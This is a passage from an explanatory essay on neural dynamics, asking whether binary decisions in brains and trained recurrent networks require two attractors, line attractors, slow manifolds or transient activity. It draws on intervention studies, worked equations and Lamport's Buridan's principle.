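### Pushing the activity

Interventions can move the activity to states it would rarely reach by itself, and can separate a circuit's own dynamics from its input. The best-known example for a two-way choice is a study of mice by Inagaki and colleagues, which Genkin and colleagues later used to check their method. During a short delay, the mice had to remember which movement to make. In a frontal area that helps plan movements, the activity drifted during the delay towards one end point for each direction of movement. The researchers briefly shifted the activity with optogenetics, which controls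 neurons with light. The activity usually returned to the same end point, but occasionally it went to the other one, and the mouse then made the wrong movement.

The main alternative to two attractors is a line attractor. With a line attractor, activity pushed along the line should stay where the push left it, and different pushes should leave it in different places. Activity that instead returns to one of two end points fits two attractors much better.

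However, the recorded activity would also return to x = h after any push if, as in the example with hidden input h, unrecorded neurons held the choice and kept sending the same input. The occasional switches are evidence against this, because a push to x alone would never change h. But the light may also have affected the unrecorded neurons, directly or through their connections with the recorded area. There would then still be two attractors, but they would belong to a larger circuit. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether there are further end points, because the task had only two correct movements.

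In later models of the same area, activity reaches these end points by a more complicated route. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fits networks whose activity is strongly non-normal, meaning that the directions of growth and decay are not perpendicular, so a disturbance can grow for a while before it decays. It reports that the activity still reliably ends at one of two choice attractors.

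### What interventions add to a fitted model

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, worked out what recordings can determine with and without interventions. Their hidden state moves in steps:

x[k+1] = g(x[k]) + noise

The noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance at every state, and a smooth, one-to-one function turns the hidden state into the recorded activity. Under these and some milder conditions, they proved that any two models that predict exactly the same recordings have hidden states related by

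x̂ = Mx + c

where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant. Constant noise thus does for several variables roughly what it did for the monkeys' single variable. This kind of map is a smooth recoding, so both models have the same number of attractors. In principle, then, we can count attractors without intervening at all.

The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the probabilities of all possible recordings. With Gaussian noise, these include rare visits to every part of the state space. Real data are limited, and in one simulation with two wells, Tolle and colleagues found that even a flexible model failed to recover the transitions between attractors when trained on data without interventions. The proof also requires the hidden state to contain everything that affects its own future. In the example with hidden input, x meets this condition only if we add h to the state.

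The interventions in their model set some of the hidden variables to values that depend only on the stimulation and noise, so for that step those variables don't depend on their own past. If, for every pair of hidden variables, some intervention sets one of them but not the other, then M can only reorder and rescale the variables. We don't need this to count attractors, but it lets us predict the effect of new combinations of interventions.

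They tested the method on three simulated decision models with two hidden variables each: a single sink, a line attractor and a pair of wells. Without interventions, such systems can produce recordings that nobody can tell apart. The model with two wells used

dx₁/dt = −0.6x₁³ + 2x₁ + 0.1

which has sinks at about 1.85 and −1.80 and an unstable point at −0.05. The training data were 40 trials with random interventions of strength up to 3 in either direction, enough to carry the state past both sinks. A flexible model recovered all three systems. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the two wells into a single fixed point, since a linear rule can't have two separate sinks. So interventions did not help when the model was too simple to contain the answer.

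The published flow fields come from the best of ten training runs for each model, but the flexible model was also significantly more accurate across runs on the system with two wells. Tolle and colleagues also predicted how recordings from a macaque and from people respond to electrical stimulation, but they compared the three decision models only in simulation. In a real brain, stimulation usually adds to the ongoing activity of many cells rather than setting a hidden variable to a known value, as the method assumes. Before using the method to count a brain's attractors, we would have to check how closely the stimulation meets that assumption and whether it reaches both sides of the supposed boundary.

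## Can a network make a binary choice without two attractors?

Yes, because the division between left and right can come from the readout instead of the network's dynamics. In the best-known case, the network adds up evidence by moving along a line attractor, and the readout depends only on which half of the line the state is on.

### Adding up evidence along a line

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, build a line attractor from two units that inhibit each other. If we add evidence u, which excites the first unit and inhibits the second, their model becomes

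dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − wx₂ + u/2]₊
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − wx₁ − u/2]₊

Here w is the strength of the inhibition, which they set to 1, and the brackets turn negative totals into zero. As long as both totals are positive, the difference v = x₁ − x₂ and the sum s = x₁ + x₂ follow

dv/dt = u
ds/dt = 2 − 2s

The sum soon settles at 1, while the difference, v, is a running total of the evidence, u. If u is 0.1 for 4 time units, v rises from 0 to 0.4 and stays there after the evidence ends.

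Without evidence, every state on the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is a fixed point, with an eigenvalue of 0 along the segment and −2 across it. The whole segment counts as one attractor. Its individual points are not attractors, because a state displaced slightly along the segment does not return. Constant evidence pushes the state to one end, so the network still has only one attractor.

Now suppose the robot goes right if v is above zero when the trial ends, and left otherwise. The motion doesn't mark the point v = 0, but the readout does, and observers who translate the readout along with the state agree on that point. So the absence of two attractors doesn't show that the network makes no choice, or that an analyst has read the choice into its activity.

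This kind of choice is more vulnerable to disturbances, however. If a disturbance takes v from 0.4 to 0.1, v stays at 0.1, and a second disturbance of the same size in the same direction reverses the action. With two sinks, the state would recover from the first disturbance if it had enough time before the second.

### How a small change breaks the line

The line exists only if w is exactly 1. For other values, the difference follows

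dv/dt = (w − 1)v + u

If w is 1.01 and there is no evidence, v = 0 becomes a saddle and the two ends of the line become sinks. If w is 0.99, the only attractor is a sink at v = 0. If w stays at 1 but the constant input to the first unit rises from 1 to 1.01, v drifts upwards by 0.01 per time unit until it reaches a single sink at the right-hand end.

The same thing happens in larger networks. A line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero at every point, and almost any change in the weights makes it slightly positive or negative. Khona and Fiete describe the requirement as feedback that exactly cancels the decay of activity. Synapses fluctuate constantly, so a brain is unlikely to meet this condition exactly. Ságodi and colleagues also tested a six-neuron model of how a fly keeps track of its heading, in which the fixed points form a closed ring. Small random changes to the weights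 left between 2 and 12 separate fixed points.

These changes matter much less during a short trial. The table shows v and the error rates for the two-unit network after the evidence has brought v to 0.4 and stopped. The values of v are without noise. Each error rate is the share of runs in which v is below zero when we add white noise of strength D = 0.001 to v.

| w | Attractors | v after 10 units | Errors after 10 | v after 100 units | Errors after 100 |
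|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | one sink | 0.36 | 0.4% | 0.15 | 31% |
| 1 | one line | 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.40 | 19% |
| 1.01 | two sinks | 0.44 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 9% |

After 10 units, all three networks nearly always give the right answer, so telling them apart by their errors would take thousands of trials. After 100 units, they differ a great deal.

Ságodi and colleagues explain the similarity with a theorem by Fenichel. The theorem applies when states approach a bounded line or ring of fixed points much faster than they move along it. After a small enough change to the rule, a smooth curve of the same shape survives close to the original. This curve still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay on it, though they may leave at the ends. Ságodi and colleagues call it a slow manifold because motion along it is slow everywhere, whether it has few or many fixed points.

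They also show that the distance a state moves in time t, averaged over all starting points on the curve, is at most t times the highest speed along the curve. In the two-unit network with w = 1.01, v changes by at most about 0.01 per time unit, or 0.1 in a trial of 10 units. This limit is of little use over long periods, for which the fixed points determine where the state ends up.

### What training produces

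*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) made line attractors a leading explanation of how trained networks choose. The researchers recorded neurons in monkeys that judged either the colour or the direction of the same moving dots, depending on a cue. They then trained a network on a similar task, in which it had to output +1 for one choice and −1 for the other at the end of the stimulus.

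With the sensory input off, the network had a row of approximate fixed points for each context. Each fixed point had one eigenvalue close to zero, and the others had strongly negative real parts. Relevant evidence moved the state along the row, and the sign of a weighted sum of the activities gave the choice. So the network worked much like the two-unit accumulator, but each row also had a sink at each end, one for each choice.

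Mante and colleagues trained two further versions of their network. They trained one on strong evidence only, without internal noise, so it didn't have to add up evidence for long. It developed a saddle between two sinks, and its state moved quickly from the saddle to one of the sinks. They trained the other to reproduce an accumulating signal with added "urgency", a steady push towards a decision. It had a single sink in each context, with a curve of slow points leading to it. All three versions used the same mechanism to select the relevant evidence.

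The version with a single sink is weaker evidence than it looks, because its target was only one of two signals that race to a bound, and a complete decision would need both. But the version with a saddle shows that changing the training conditions can replace a near-line with two well-separated basins.

Marraffa and colleagues found that the original network's supposed line attractor is a slow path into a sink. They also found the two choice sinks at every input they tested, including zero. The network therefore has three attractors while it waits, although its handling of noisy evidence can fairly be described as accumulation.

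Training can also produce separate attractors when the task doesn't require them. *Continuous or discrete attractors in neural circuits* (Bernacchia, 2018) studies a network whose connections keep changing with its activity. Each neuron has a preferred stimulus on a continuous scale. If the stimuli are distributed in the same way as the neurons' preferences, and the external input is strong enough, the network can learn a continuous attractor. If some groups of stimuli are overrepresented relative to those preferences, it learns a separate attractor for each group. A network trained mostly on clear "left" and clear "right" examples could therefore acquire two attractors, even if its readout would have worked equally well without them.

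Ságodi and colleagues trained networks of several types and sizes to remember an angle. In all the solutions they analysed, the memory lay on a slow manifold, most often a ring of alternating sinks and saddles. Networks with different numbers of fixed points could be equally accurate over the 256 steps of a training trial but differ greatly in the long run. These networks stored a continuous quantity rather than a binary choice, but the same reasoning applies to a line with a threshold. A network may happen to develop two sinks during training and still work as an accumulator for the length of a trial.

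### Many ways onto the same line

Even networks that share a line attractor can solve the same task differently. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) worked out the ways their solutions can differ in tasks with two contexts. A brief pulse of evidence displaces the state by a vector i. Once the displacement across the line has decayed, the state has moved along the line by s · i, where s is the selection vector. In the two-unit network, s is (1, −1) if we measure position by v, so a pulse of (0.2, 0) moves v by 0.2, and a pulse of (0.1, 0.1) has no lasting effect.

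A pulse should move the state further when it is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Pagan and colleagues write the difference between the two contexts as

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where Δ means the difference between contexts and a bar means their average. The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the recurrent dynamics. They divide the first term again, according to whether the input changes along the line or at right angles to it, which makes three components. Any network that solves the task with parallel lines in the two contexts uses some mixture of them.

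The 1,000 trained networks mostly relied on a change in s. But networks with any mixture of mechanisms can be built by hand, and their averaged activity looked much like that of the trained ones. A survey of trained networks can therefore miss whole classes of solutions, so finding two sinks in all of them would not show that the task requires two sinks.

The researchers also trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a 1.3-second series of sound pulses. In the seven rats with recordings, the mixtures differed between individuals, and even between the location and pitch tasks in the same rat. If context changes a pulse's effect only gradually, the theory predicts that context should change the influence of late pulses on the rat's choice less than that of early pulses. The recordings and choices agreed with this prediction (correlation −0.73). This supports accumulation along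 a line, but a slow manifold would behave almost identically for 1.3 seconds.

Other solutions depart further from simple addition. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* describes a trained network whose dynamics differ from those of linear integrators, although its largest component of activity closely follows the ideal decision variable (R² = 0.91).

### When the trial ends before the network settles

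A trial may end long before the network reaches an attractor, especially if the state starts near a saddle. If the saddle has one positive eigenvalue λ and we treat the growth as exponential all the way, a small distance d from the basin boundary reaches 1 after a time of

(1/λ) ln(1/d)

With λ = 1 and d = 0.001, this is about 7 time units. In the two-unit network with w = 1.01, λ is 0.01, so the time for the same d is about 690. That network has two sinks, but a state that starts near the middle won't get close to either of them in a trial of 10 time units.

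Which description is more useful depends on λT, where T is the length of the trial. In the solution of dv/dt = λv + u, evidence that arrives at time t has grown by a factor of e^(λ(T − t)) by the end of the trial. With λ = 0.01 and T = 10, the earliest evidence counts about 1.1 times as much as the latest, so the network is close to a perfect accumulator. With λ = 1 and the same T, the factor would be about 22,000. In practice the state leaves the neighbourhood of the saddle before the trial ends, and the early evidence determines the choice.

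Observers related by a smooth recoding also agree on λT, even if they measure time in different units, but they can disagree on the speed along a slow manifold.

### Buridan's principle

A continuous system can't guarantee a decision between two options by a deadline, however fast it is. Lamport (1984) proves this in *Buridan's Principle* with the old puzzle of a donkey between two bales of hay. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, the donkey starts at x, and A(x) is its position after time t. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A is continuous, it can't jump from 0 to 1, so for every t there are starting points that leave the donkey still between the bales.

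Lamport concludes that no continuous device can make a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input can take a continuous range of values. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017) gives a more formal version, in which there are always some inputs for which the device takes arbitrarily long to decide.

A network with two sinks is a device of this kind. Suppose we count the small example as decided once x is above 0.5 or below −0.5. About 26 in every million starting states drawn evenly between −1 and 1 are then still undecided after 10 time units, by the same calculation as for the misplaced threshold. Longer trials shrink this share but never reduce it to zero.

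Although v is always either above zero or not, a threshold readout doesn't avoid the problem if the physical device that compares v with zero has a continuous output. Some values of v near zero will leave that output between "left" and "right" at the deadline. A simulated network whose readout checks the sign of a stored number does avoid the problem, because the number is already discrete. In a robot with analogue sensors, the problem occurs instead at the step that converts a voltage into a digital number.

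Lamport considers two other ways the donkey might avoid getting stuck. It could follow a special rule whenever it can't decide, but then it has to decide whether it is undecided. Random vibrations could instead push it away from the balance point. They make it practically impossible to keep the donkey undecided on purpose, but they can also push it towards that point.

Computer engineers meet the same problem when an outside signal arrives just as a circuit checks for it. They allow extra time, because in a well-designed circuit the chance of remaining undecided falls exponentially with time, as in the small example. Psychologists seem to have overlooked the problem. Lamport cites two models in which decision time grows without limit as the stimulus approaches the point where the correct answer changes, and notes that researchers still drew their curves as if decision time were bounded.

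The principle applies to both networks with two sinks and accumulators, so a rare trial without a decision is not evidence against either. Such a trial does show that we have to look at how the readout works. If the comparing device must also hold its answer after the trial, it could do so with two stable states of its own, like a switch. The accumulator alone would have one attractor, but the accumulator and switch together would have two.

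### Choices carried by transient activity

Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024) would give attractors a much smaller role. In *Biological computations*, they argue that living systems have to keep responding to changing signals, and that a system resting in an attractor responds poorly. They favour transients, meaning activity on its way from one state to another.

Their main example is a cell that moves towards a growth factor, a chemical signal that activates receptors on the cell's surface. If the receptor network has two stable states, a pulse of the chemical switches it from low to high activity, where it stays after the pulse ends. In simulations, such a cell keeps moving in its first direction unless a later signal is about seven times as strong. Koch and colleagues found that real cells operate just outside the range with two stable states, where a ghost replaces the high state. High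 activity then lasts about 40 minutes on average after a pulse, although the chemical reactions involved take less than a minute. The cell can keep its direction through a gap in the signal and still turn when a new signal arrives.

A ghost can carry a left-or-right choice in the same way. In the small example, a readout with a deadline gave "left" even after the left-hand sink had disappeared.

Koch and colleagues also object that fixed points move when the input changes, so the system never rests at one. The echo index avoids this problem by counting stable responses to the whole input sequence instead of fixed points. A network with two sinks can still respond to new evidence, because strong enough evidence removes the sink for the choice it contradicts.

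The case for attractors is strongest when a network has to hold a choice through noise. Near an attractor, the dynamics correct small errors, which Khona and Fiete describe as denoising. Koch and colleagues accept that attractors explain robustness. They reject one kind of transient, in which the state passes along a chain of saddles, because moderate noise easily pushes the state off its path. Ghosts tolerate noise better, but they don't hold the state indefinitely.

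In the two-unit network, a fading trace (w = 0.99) and a pair of sinks (w = 1.01) were almost equally reliable after 10 time units. After 100 time units, the trace was wrong in 31% of runs and the sinks in 9%. These sinks are weak because w is so close to 1. In the system dx/dt = x − x³, which has stronger sinks, the same noise would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ time units on average to move a state from a sink to the boundary.

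Ghosts also need careful tuning. Raising u from 0.385 to 0.4 in the small example cuts the longest stay on the left from about 240 time units to less than 20. The cell experiments suggest that biological systems can sometimes be tuned this carefully, but a sink is more reliable for holding a choice through a delay of unknown length.

*Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* notes that a single network can produce both transient activity and attracting states, and reports signs of both in the same recordings. Transient activity could carry the evidence while the choice forms, and a sink could then hold the result until it is time to act. If the action follows at once, the sink may be unnecessary. Recordings may not show which mechanism a brain uses. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, two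 mechanisms fit the activity of monkeys' neurons equally well, and one of them relies on transient amplification.
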